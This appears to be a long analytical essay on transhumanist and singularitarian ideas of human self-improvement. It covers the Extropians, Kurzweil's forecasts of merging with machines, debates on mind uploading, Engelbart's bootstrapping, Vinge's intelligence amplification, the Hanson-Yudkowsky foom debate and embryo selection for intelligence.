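More added a warning to his forecast. People easily become attached to beliefs that promise salvation, and he feared that many would treat the singularity as a "Future Rapture", after the Christian belief that God will suddenly carry the saved to a better place. He thought the danger was greatest when people expect the singularity at a definite moment, as the inevitable result of other people's work. He called those who wait for it this way "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of a "distressing number" of advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, and who trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died.

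More had objected to this attitude for years. In the 1996 version he contrasted optimism that leads to action with faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve people's problems. A superintelligence that rescues everyone would belong on the same list. Forste made a related point in his message that year by distinguishing the possibility of unlimited progress from the "old bad idea" that progress is inevitable. People have a reason to work for progress if it is possible but not guaranteed.

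Critics made the religious comparison with less sympathy. The phrase "rapture for nerds" came from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, and the science journalist John Horgan repeated it. In *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), a version of which was circulating by January 2002, James Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, traced the idea of the singularity to millenarianism, the hope for a sudden and total transformation of the world that recurs in many cultures. He said Extropians generally dismissed the dangers of new technology. He also thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it requires no particular collective action, and each of them could prepare for it alone by keeping up with technology and becoming posthuman.

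Hughes accused the Extropians of political passivity, not laziness, and he saw self-improvement itself as a form of that passivity. The Extropian he described might exercise, study and try every new enhancement, and still do nothing about the dangers that people face together. More's call for personal responsibility therefore does not answer him. The objection has some force, because being fit and well read hardly protects anyone from a biological weapon, More's own example of how humanity might end.

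Yudkowsky replied to Hughes on the mailing list on 6 January 2002, arguing that wishing for something is no evidence that it is impossible. People told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew, and aeroplanes still worked. Critics therefore had to address the technical arguments for the singularity, he argued, before explaining the belief as religious fervour. He added that the paper Hughes cited for the comparison mentioned the singularity only in passing and gave no evidence of a connection.

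This is a good defence of the belief's truth, but Hughes could accept it and still say that the belief makes people passive. Yudkowsky answered that part of the charge with examples. He claimed to have been the most worried participant in a debate on the list about defences against self-copying nanomachines, so believing in the singularity had not made him careless about risk. He answered the claim that the singularity needs no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He had also asked all singularitarians to act. He could think of only two cases of people who planned only to save themselves, and he said that singularity communities soon marginalized such people.

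The examples show that someone can believe in the singularity and still work hard and fear disaster, but not how most believers behaved. Yudkowsky also insisted that the singularity's advocates were a separate group from the Extropians, so his examples do little to defend the Extropians. More's remark about unhealthy longevity advocates is equally weak evidence against the Extropians, because he gave no numbers and did not compare these people with others of the same age and background.

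In his reply to More, Kurzweil was less troubled by the comparison with religion. He suggested, without offering evidence, that people may long for salvation because they anticipate the singularity, in which case religion took the idea from that anticipation. He shared More's dislike of passivity and agreed that technology could go badly wrong. But he did not believe that a cultural rebellion could stop technological progress, since two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected it. On this view, people can influence how the technology turns out but have little influence over whether it comes, which leaves them with less to do than More supposed.

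Hughes later extended his diagnosis to pessimists. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) reproduces the abstract of an essay in which he argued that technological utopians and prophets of technological doom both inherit millenarian habits of thought, which lead them to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and sometimes to become fatalistic. People may do nothing because they expect either rescue or ruin, so giving up belief in a happy singularity isn't enough to cure passivity.

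### Self-help, libertarian politics and evidence of improvement

Journalists in the 1990s thought the Extropian programme was less new than its members did. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) traced it to the pop therapies of the 1970s, self-help economic individualism and work-out culture, and joked that the Extropians wanted an end to "big government and cellulite". The Observer called it "a kind of lifestyle futurism". In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher sympathetic to transhumanism, described More's creed as a mixture of Ayn Rand's hostility to the state and Nietzsche's rejection of ordinary morality. More had compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's superman, though he insisted that this figure would "exude benevolence" and was not a plunderer.

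More's 1996 reading list supports the journalists. It includes Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* and Harry Browne's *How I Found Freedom in an Unfree World*, and Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* is among the ten books he recommended first. In the same document, he wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system coordinated by markets. Hughes's description of transhumanist politics as generally a "militant" libertarianism fits that sentence well, but it fits the 1998 version less well. By then More had replaced the principle of spontaneous order with "Open Society", and he accepted that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of free institutions.

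Self-improvement can also be separated from the Extropians' politics. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) opens with a remark by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg that transhumanism has no fixed political niche and people attach it to the views they already hold. Hughes adds that since the Enlightenment, people of every political ideology have hoped to improve the human condition through reason and science. He himself preferred democratic alternatives.

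Individualism limits what the Extropian duty can achieve. If survival depends on humanity as a whole becoming wiser, a voluntary movement that leads by example would have to persuade nearly everyone, including the people most likely to misuse power. By Hughes's account, contemporary transhumanism grew out of the internet culture of affluent white American men, who could afford the books, drugs and free time more easily than most. These limits matter much less if growth is simply good for the person who grows, so the Extropian programme can serve the value version but is a poor answer to the safety version.

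It is hard to establish whether the Extropians improved themselves. More told Kurzweil that he had taken reasonable measures to lengthen his life since his early teens. Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, mentions that some transhumanists choose a healthy lifestyle or arrange for cryonic suspension, in which technicians preserve the body at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Some Extropians took new names, as More had. In *The Principles of Extropy*, José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute, recalls conferences, meetings, parties, online debates and documentaries. These activities show that members took the ideas seriously and enjoyed one another's company, but not that anyone became wiser, kinder or better at reasoning. Cryonics depends on future medicine, and a person can sign up for it without changing in any other way.

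Better evidence would compare members' health, judgement or conduct before and after they joined, and compare any changes with those in similar people who did not join. The second comparison matters because a movement that attracts educated and ambitious people will have impressive members whatever it teaches. None of these accounts makes either comparison. More's complaint about the longevity advocates comes closest to an insider's assessment, but it concerns diet and exercise, which are much easier to improve and check than wisdom.

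## Kurzweil's claim that people will grow by merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to improve mostly by taking technology into their bodies and brains, whereas the Extropians expected them to work on themselves. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) described the singularity as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". If he is right, human intelligence will rise along with machine intelligence, and nobody will have to bring people up to the machines' level separately.

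Kurzweil changes his account slightly in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he treats the merger as a "precursor" to the singularity. The singularity itself, he writes, comes when machine intelligence that can change its own design improves so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". On this account, machines bring about the singularity by redesigning themselves, and the merger determines who can follow it. The 2001 statement therefore supports the definitional version of the human-growth requirement, while the 2005 account allows for a singularity in which people fall behind, though Kurzweil predicts that they won't.

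### How the merger is supposed to happen

Kurzweil's prediction depends on three developments. The first is cheaper computing. He estimated that about 10^16 calculations per second would match a human brain, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every year. At that rate, a thousand dollars would buy the equivalent of one brain by 2020 and of a thousand brains by 2030. He knew that engineers could not shrink transistors forever, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend. They would be the sixth technology to do so, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

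The second is reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods in enough detail to reproduce them. In 2005 researchers had mathematical models of about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and Kurzweil said the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He thought the job was manageable because the genome, which holds the instructions for growing a brain, compresses to about 23 million bytes. Engineers would then use the brain's methods to build machines as intelligent as people.

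The third is the nanorobot, a machine the size of a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries of the brain and exchange signals with neurons. They would first do medical work, such as destroying pathogens, and later provide virtual reality, direct communication between brains and extra capacity for thought. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and Kurzweil expected the nanorobots to multiply that number by a million.

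His dates in 2005 were as follows:

| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| about 2010 | supercomputers match the brain's computing power |
| 2020s | nanotechnology matures |
| mid-2020s | effective models of the whole brain |
| end of the 2020s | machines with human-level intelligence |
| 2030s | most of a person's intelligence is nonbiological |
| 2045 | the singularity |

He derived these dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress, the 1980s count as five and the 1970s as two and a half, so the whole twentieth century comes to about 20 years. The ten decades after 2000 count as 20, 40, 80 and so on, which adds up to roughly 20,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but progress has no standard unit, so the law is much harder to check than a trend in computer prices.

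*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's predicted dates of 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the singularity. However, he now expects nanorobots later than he once did. In 2024 he predicted that they would greatly lengthen people's lives in the 2030s, and that people would upload their minds by the 2040s.

The forecast about the brain has done worst, since the mid-2020s have passed without effective models of the whole human brain. The philosopher Nicholas Agar anticipated the difficulty in his book *Humanity's End* (2010), which Falao (2016) summarises in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*. Chip designers only have to make each chip better than the last, whereas people modelling the brain have to reach a definite goal without knowing how much detail it will take. Even if they progress quickly, they can't predict when they will reach it.

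Engineers have built capable AI systems by training them on enormous quantities of text and other data, without first working out how each region of the brain operates. Kurzweil's plan, however, relies on the same knowledge of the brain for both intelligent machines and the means of joining people to them, so the two should arrive at about the same time. If engineers can build the machines without that knowledge, the means of joining people to them may come decades later. Kurzweil answered the safety argument by saying that people's ability to use new power would grow automatically with the power, and a long delay would leave little support for that answer.

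### Living long enough to benefit

Kurzweil does give individuals one task, which is to stay alive. He describes three "bridges". The first is a health programme, published with the physician Terry Grossman in *Fantastic Voyage*, that he believed would keep most people alive until biotechnology matured. Biotechnology, the second bridge, would keep them alive until the third, nanotechnology and human-level AI, which he thought would let them live indefinitely.

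The reasoning depends on medicine adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, so that they end the year with more life ahead of them than when they began. In 2001 Kurzweil said that life expectancy was rising by over a hundred days a year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. In 2011 it was rising far more slowly than that. Life expectancy at birth also rises when fewer infants die, which does not extend the lives of people already in middle age.

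This job is much smaller than the one More gave the Extropians. A selfish person can watch their diet as well as a generous one, and doing so doesn't make the singularity more likely. Once the technology exists, people mainly have to obtain it. Kurzweil expected that to be easy, since the price of information technology falls by about half every year. He said a new device took about ten years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and he expected that time to shrink to two or three years by the mid-2020s.

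### Love, beauty and the direction of evolution

Kurzweil also expects people to grow in ways that have little to do with calculation. He says that as living things and technologies evolve, they become more intelligent, knowledgeable, creative, beautiful and loving, qualities that religious traditions attribute to God without limit. He therefore regards evolution as a spiritual process and the singularity as an explosion of these higher values.

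Kurzweil assumes most of this. The more than forty graphs in his book show measures of information, such as the price of computing. He offers no comparable measure of love and does not explain why love should increase with processing speed. A critic in The New York Review of Books objects that evolution has no goal in Darwin's theory, and compares Kurzweil's view with that of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who saw evolution as a steady increase in complexity.

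Kurzweil's own examples also count against him. He told More that the twentieth century's wars barely slowed technology. If he is right, rapid technical progress did not prevent those wars or the terrible moral failures of that century. He also warns that terrorists could use biotechnology to make a deadly virus. His optimism depends on greater intelligence making people morally better, and whether it does is a separate and much older question.

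Even if evolution had a direction, people might have no reason to follow it. In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Blackford (2021) makes this point against Ted Chu, who, like Kurzweil, thinks that humanity should serve cosmic evolution. Blackford asks where such an obligation could come from if it does not connect with anything people already value. The same question applies to Kurzweil, who calls ever-growing intelligence "part of our destiny". He can partly answer it, since most people want health and knowledge. But these are ordinary human wishes, and they do not guarantee that evolution will make anyone more loving.

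### Whether the merged person is still the same person

Kurzweil thinks the biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity, while the capacity of the machine part doubles every year. Ten years after the two are equal, the biological part would do about a thousandth of the thinking, and after twenty years about a millionth. Kurzweil accepts this, saying in the interview *Thought Experiments* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2005) that biological thinking will become "relatively insignificant". This raises the question of whether the machine part's growth counts as growth of the person.

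He answers that a person is a pattern. The atoms in a body change constantly but the pattern stays, and he compares it to the shape that water keeps as it flows past a rock. On this view, a person continues to exist if the pattern continues in a new material.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists four possible places for people in a world with superhuman machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, because he would rather be the machines' peer than their inferior. This could happen before superhuman machines exist or afterwards, perhaps with the machines' help. But he thinks people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, so he asks whether anyone could survive that.

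Chalmers imagines tiny devices that replace a brain's neurons one at a time. Each device learns to respond to signals exactly as its neuron did, and then takes over. Since every replacement does the same job, the person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or continue. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron would have ended a full mental life, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the person would be losing experiences such as sight or hearing while sincerely reporting that everything was normal. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely continues, though he admits that nobody knows why brains are conscious.

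Another question is whether the conscious being at the end is the same person. Suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. If no single operation turns him into someone else, he is still Dave at the end. But if they instead scan his brain and start up a copy while the original Dave sits in the next room, the copy seems to be a different person. It is not obvious why killing the original would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers thinks that a person would probably survive the gradual process. He is unsure whether a person would survive a sudden, destructive one, so he would hesitate to undergo it.

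These arguments support Kurzweil less than they seem to, because they concern replacements that do exactly what the old neurons did, whereas he wants additions that do vastly more. A mind with a million times as many connections does not keep its old pattern, but neither does a child's mind as it becomes an adult's, and people call that growth. The comparison works if the new parts take on the person's memories, attachments and aims, and develop from them. If they come with aims of their own, the person is more like a passenger than someone who has grown. Which of these happens depends on how people design the connection, so we cannot predict it from Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power.

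### Agar's case for stopping early

Agar thinks people should use some of this technology and refuse the rest. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he accepts that replacing outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, might be desirable. But he thinks it would be irrational to go past the point where circuits become the main vehicle of a person's mind.

Agar bases this on John Searle's argument that computers cannot think. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following an English rule book. People outside believe that the room understands Chinese, but Searle is only matching shapes. Searle says that computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, someone who uploads has died, and the machine left behind has no experiences. Agar claims only that nobody can be certain that Searle is wrong, and that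 a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that Searle is right is enough to make uploading a bad bet.

Let *A* be the value of a person's life if they keep their brain, *C* the value of a successful upload, and *p* the chance that uploads can think. If death counts as zero, the bet on uploading has the higher expected value when *pC* is greater than *A*. With *p* at 80 per cent, *C* has to be only just over 1.25 times *A*, and Kurzweil expects it to be far higher than that. Agar replies in effect that *A* will be high, because by the time uploading is possible, medicine may have made people ageless by repairing their biological brains and bodies.

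Many people would refuse a one-in-five risk of death whatever the reward, and it is hard to fault them. But Agar makes the stronger claim that "only the irrational among us will freely upload". Someone who accepts the calculation and values the reward highly enough does not seem irrational.

In *Searle's wager*, Levy objects that a rule against actions that might cause death gives no guidance, because too many actions, such as driving to work, fall under it. This is a good objection to a rule that forbids any risk, but in the 2011 paper Agar accepts that a tiny risk would not be enough to rule out an action. Levy also thinks the risk of uploading is smaller than Agar supposes, and this is probably the more important disagreement. Agar continued the exchange in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012).

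Some transhumanists think the dispute doesn't address Kurzweil's view. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* rejects copying the mind and killing the body as self-defeating, and says Kurzweil instead proposes adding nonbiological parts to a living person. This fairly describes his account of the 2030s, but Agar's argument also covers gradual replacement. A person whose biological thinking has become insignificant has passed Agar's limit even if their original brain remains.

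Agar has a broader objection that does not depend on whether computers can think. He supports moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what people can already achieve, and rejects radical enhancement far beyond them. His benchmarks include Einstein's intellect and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. He argues that some experiences have value for human beings in particular, and that radically enhanced people would lose them. They might, for example, drift away from their families and the causes they used to care about.

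Blackford doubts that all human beings share a detailed set of values, and he suggests that impatience with human limits may itself be a human trait, so human values need not include staying human. According to Falao, Bostrom made a similar reply to Agar in 2007, arguing that many people want to stay in excellent health instead of growing sick and dying, which their present bodies cannot fully allow. Agar answered that Bostrom should consider the values people already have, not those they would hold after radical enhancement. But Falao points out that people already want to be free of disease. Agar's 2007 essay, which started the exchange, offers a better defence. It argues that parents love their own children more than other people's cleverer ones, and that people may be attached to their humanity in the same way, even if something objectively superior is available.

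The comparison is persuasive for anyone who feels that attachment, but it gives no reason to stop people who do not. Blackford thinks a different problem supports Agar's case better. Radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge it, so their satisfaction afterwards would not prove that they had chosen well. He recommends moving in small steps, partly because enhanced and unenhanced people might stop sympathising with each other. Agar does not object to very large changes spread over many generations. Kurzweil also promises small steps, but he wants them all to happen within a few decades.

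### Whether people could keep pace

A merger can let people keep up with machines only if the human part does not slow the whole down. Kurzweil says connections between neurons handle about 200 signals a second and are at least a million times slower than electronics. If the brain does even a small share of a merged mind's work, it becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. This is why Chalmers expects people to give up the biological core.

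A separate machine has no such limit, because it does not have to wait for a human brain. Kurzweil himself says that nonbiological intelligence will redesign itself in faster and faster cycles. A merged person could let the machine part work alone and look only at the results, as a company director might with engineers' designs. But approving the designs does not make the director a better engineer, and the director may not understand them.

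Human enhancements also take longer to test. In the Asimov's interview, Kurzweil complained that medical regulators delay useful treatments, while programmers need no such approval for software. His comparison implies that a company can improve its AI many times in the years it takes to show that a brain implant is safe.

Kurzweil also blurs the difference between the world's computing power and people's intelligence. In 2001 he estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations a second, that machines performed about a millionth of that, and that machines would overtake people around 2030. In 2005 he wrote of "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence". But a data centre is not part of anyone's mind merely because it exists, so total computing power could grow a billionfold without changing how most people think.

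Kurzweil thinks people who refuse to merge will hardly notice the singularity. He expects machines to meet all these people's material and emotional needs with a tiny fraction of the machines' capacity, and to seem to be "transcendent servants". These people are in much the same position as those looked after by the benevolent machine in the earlier thought experiment. Kurzweil therefore does not think that people have to grow to survive. Their safety depends on the machines being friendly, and the first protection he suggests against a hostile AI is a more intelligent AI.

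Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued more defensively that people should merge with AI because it may otherwise leave them behind. Both have helped found companies that work on connecting brains to computers, Musk with Neuralink and Altman with Merge Labs. Their argument gives a reason to merge, but it does not show that a merger would work, and it has the same problem of speed as Kurzweil's.

Existing implants do much less than the merger requires. Cochlear implants carry sound into the nervous system of deaf people. Neuralink's first volunteers, who were paralysed, used their implants to move a cursor, and university researchers have converted brain signals into text for people who cannot speak. These devices restore abilities that most people already have. Agar observes that engineers need not stop at the normal level, and that an artificial memory built for patients with Alzheimer's disease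 might be adjusted to outperform a healthy one. That may be so, but moving a cursor by thought, like using a good keyboard, is not a step towards thinking better.

A fair test of the merger would give healthy volunteers an implant connected to an AI system and compare their reasoning with that of similar people using the same system through a screen. Kurzweil said in 2001 that people were already intimate with technology they carried in their pockets. An implant would have to make people more intelligent than a phone does, and some of the improvement would have to remain when the AI was switched off. Otherwise the volunteers would have gained faster access to the AI, with their own minds largely unchanged.

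## Raising human intelligence as a route to the singularity

People might become more capable without implants, through better tools, better ways of thinking or the selection of children with a genetic advantage, and could then bring about the singularity. This idea belongs to the causal version of the human-growth requirement, which in its strict form implies that people today are not clever enough to build a superintelligence. Most writers who favour this route claim only that it is easier or safer than building a separate machine, which doesn't imply that human growth is necessary.

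### Engelbart and bootstrapping

The engineer Douglas Engelbart invented the computer mouse as a small part of his plan to make people better at solving problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that the intellectual achievement of people in his day had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He thought their brains were good enough for much harder problems, but their equipment and habits held them back. He saw no reason why people could not gain as much in intellectual power as they had gained in mobility since the days of horses and sailing boats.

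People already extend their natural abilities in four ways, according to Engelbart:

- artifacts, which are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers;
- language, by which he meant the concepts a person uses to divide up the world, and the symbols for them;
- methodology, or the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems;
- training, which makes the person skilled in using the other three.

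Engelbart called the whole combination an H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for his aim of making this system more intelligent, but added that it did not imply any attempt to increase native intelligence.

Engelbart expected a change in one part of the system to spread to the others. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts, much as people now cut and paste. Writers would save time at first. Then they would draft more freely because they could easily rearrange their thoughts, and later they could adopt more complicated ways of working that nobody would attempt with a typewriter.

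Engelbart also tried the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slow and imprecise, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. He suggested that if this had been the only way to write, people would have kept fewer records and made fewer long calculations. The experiment shows only that a bad tool slows writing. The rest is conjecture, but it is plausible that some thoughts are too laborious to have without a good way of recording them.

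Engelbart's research plan relied on feedback. He recommended helping computer programmers first, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works and partly because the researchers were programmers themselves. Four to six people would build tools for their own research programming, use them to work faster, and then build better ones. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' tools while another turned the results into systems for everyone else. Engelbart described the first team as "lifting itself by the bootstraps", and the strategy became known as bootstrapping. In a passage reproduced in *Key Quotes*, he complained that most people who thought about computers as aids to the intellect pictured only a "one-pass improvement" and missed this feedback loop.

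The loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, with people and their tools in place of the machine. But Engelbart wanted to help diplomats, scientists and executives, because he believed the complexity of human problems was growing even faster than population and production. He did not predict a superintelligence. His aim is closer to the safety version of the requirement than to the causal one. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* likewise presents his work as a way for teams to deal with urgent challenges. Engelbart also thought people could start at once, without first learning how the mind works or how to make computers more intelligent.

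### Why Vinge hoped amplification would be easier and safer

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge presented intelligence amplification as a route to the singularity. He argued that the hardest problems of building an intelligent being "have already been solved" in humans. Someone who improves a person starts with a mind that works, so they don't have to find out what human intelligence consists of and then reproduce all of it, as they would if they built a mind from nothing. As a possible precedent, he cited speculation by some researchers that life began as an addition to growing crystals and later replaced them.

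Vinge thought intelligence amplification was already under way, mostly unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test. Even if he was right, such tests measure what people can do unaided, so a high score with a computer's help does not show how much more the person and computer could invent together. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing decision software that takes guidance from its users as well as advising them, and treating a group of people on a network as a single organism. He thought the Internet might bring about the singularity before any of his other proposals did.

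Vinge's argument from the brain's head start is weaker than it looks. Evolution has already solved the hard problems, but an engineer who wants to improve a brain has to alter a working system that nobody fully understands. A surgeon cannot test a change on a copy of the patient and delete the copy if the change makes it worse, as a programmer can with software. The success of AI systems that do not copy the brain also removes much of the difficulty that Vinge expected AI engineers to face.

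Vinge himself became more doubtful about the timing. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed his ideas on the Extropians' mailing list, he joined in and agreed that amplification might develop slowly, though it might be explosive once it happened. He then ranked the possible futures by likelihood, while admitting that it was foolish to bet. A very sudden singularity arising from many small, widely distributed devices came first. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual joining of people and machines into something like a single organism.

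He ranked second a future with no singularity, because people would never get beyond existing methods of software engineering and would fail to manage the complexity. The strict causal version is most plausible in this future. If programmers fail because the systems are too complex for human minds, then cleverer programmers, or programmers with much better tools, might be what is missing. But nobody could be sure of this in advance, since the same failure might have another cause, such as a shortage of computing power.

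Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 discussion, thought the singularity had in a sense already happened. He observed that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies design and build them. He concluded that language, money, writing and law had already joined ordinary people into superhuman intelligences. By this standard, human growth has long been part of the singularity, but only because Sullivan counts an organisation as an intelligence. Vinge was worried about minds that would think a million times faster than a human, and a company of ten thousand engineers does not do that, although it can do more than one engineer.

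Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but concluded in 1993 that he could not promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He held the same view in the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). When the editor Gardner Dozois said he hoped that superhuman minds would be enhanced humans and not pure machines, Vinge replied that people have "so much bloody baggage" that he did not know whom to trust as the first godlike human.

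Russell had made nearly the same complaint about human instincts, and it is a serious one. However, people also inherited affection for their children and sympathy for strangers, and a mind built from nothing would lack these too unless its designers managed to put them in. An enhanced person would at least begin with motives that other people recognise. Vinge seems to have found this attractive, since the best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, whose knowledge of their origins would temper any injustice.

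In the 2002 chat he also said that the routes intertwine. A better natural memory, for example, would help a person use an early brain interface. If so, people need not choose between improving themselves and improving machines, but progress on one route also speeds up the others. Cleverer people would be better at both making AI safe and building dangerous AI. Enhancement makes the singularity safer only if more of the extra intelligence goes into safety than into building dangerous AI, or if caution grows along with intelligence.

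### The dispute about Engelbart in 2008

Engelbart's plan is a rare historical test of whether people and tools can improve each other explosively. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two disagreed about what the plan shows. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that a single project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a takeoff they call "foom."

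Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools do improve one another, he said, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy much.

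Engelbart came closer to running UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But their tools did not make them radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team dispersed.

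Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the large ones, and that these usually come from a big community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI minds to succeed where a small group of people with excellent tools had failed.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the mind's work, because most of it happens in processes that people cannot observe in themselves. A word processor helps with typing and rearranging text, but not with thinking of a good argument. If Engelbart expected writers to become 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the true improvement would be 2 per cent. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, *k* would then be far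 below 1.

He compared this to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. If programmers use an optimising compiler on its own code, it may run 50 per cent faster, but it doesn't get better at finding further improvements, so the gain happens only once. Similarly, a tool might make a team 50 per cent more productive, and the improved team might then find another 10 per cent and another 1 per cent. Productivity would level off at about 1.67 times the original (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01).

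A small team also depends on everyone else. If it creates only 1 per cent of the technical progress that it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by just half a per cent. Yudkowsky thought UberTool could pull ahead of the world only if it was itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the thinking that people outside were doing. He added that no software yet written could turn an average user into another Engelbart, and that doing so would very probably require rewiring the brain directly. This leaves room for human enhancement, provided that it changes the brain and not just the tools people use.

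Both explanations could be true, since Engelbart's tools may have affected too little of the mind and his team may also have been too small. But Yudkowsky's implies that a machine doing the inventive part of the work could enter runaway self-improvement, while Hanson's implies that even that machine would need thousands of small insights from elsewhere. Hanson told Yudkowsky that he was not sure what Yudkowsky meant by "recursivity", and that he did not see why AI systems should build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do.

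The historical evidence for both views is thin. Engelbart's team lost its funding after a few years, so nobody knows what another twenty would have produced. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper, and he chose the figures of 20 and 2 per cent as illustrations, not measurements. Hanson observed in 1998 that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become any faster. This favours Engelbart, because it implies that better language, methods and organisation can do a great deal. But these took many thousands of years to develop, and an explosion would have to happen in far less time.

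AI companies now follow part of Engelbart's plan. Their programmers build programming tools and then use them to build the next ones, and Anthropic says its systems write most of its code. But the tools become much more capable each year, while the programmers do not. Machines may therefore end up doing most of the work in a loop that Engelbart designed to make people more capable.

### Choosing among embryos

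Embryo selection would raise native intelligence, which Engelbart did not try to change. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a score that predicts how the resulting child would do on intelligence tests. The doctor then transfers the embryo with the highest score. Researchers build the score by comparing many people's genomes with their test results and giving each genetic variant a small weight.

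If the scores of one couple's embryos follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the average benefit is

expected gain = *e*ₙ × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted IQ differences among the embryos, and *e*ₙ is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The value of *e*ₙ is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With an *s* of 7.5 IQ points, choosing the best of two gains about 4.2 points, the best of ten about 11.5 and the best of a hundred about 18.8. Returns diminish as the number of embryos grows, since going from ten to a hundred adds about as much as going from two to ten.

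A spread of 7.5 points follows if half of the variance in IQ comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so its variance is 225. About half of the genetic variance occurs among the children of one couple, and the rest lies between families. This leaves a quarter of 225, or 56.25, and its square root is 7.5.

The calculation also assumes that the score captures all of these genetic effects. A real score is less accurate, and the gain shrinks with the square root of the share of the population's IQ variance that it predicts:

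| Share of IQ variance that the score predicts | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (every additive effect) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 20 per cent | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 10 per cent | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 per cent | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. Some embryos fail to develop, so parents may not get the child with the highest score. A score may also predict intelligence partly by reflecting differences between families, such as wealth or schooling, which don't help in choosing between siblings. Parents may care about health as well, and the embryo with the highest score for intelligence will often not be the best one for health.

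Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, conclude that selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next fifty years. They count human ability as a major input to scientific progress, which connects the technique to the singularity. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Carl Shulman co-wrote the article while a research fellow there, so the organisation best known for its work on machine intelligence also had a researcher studying human enhancement.

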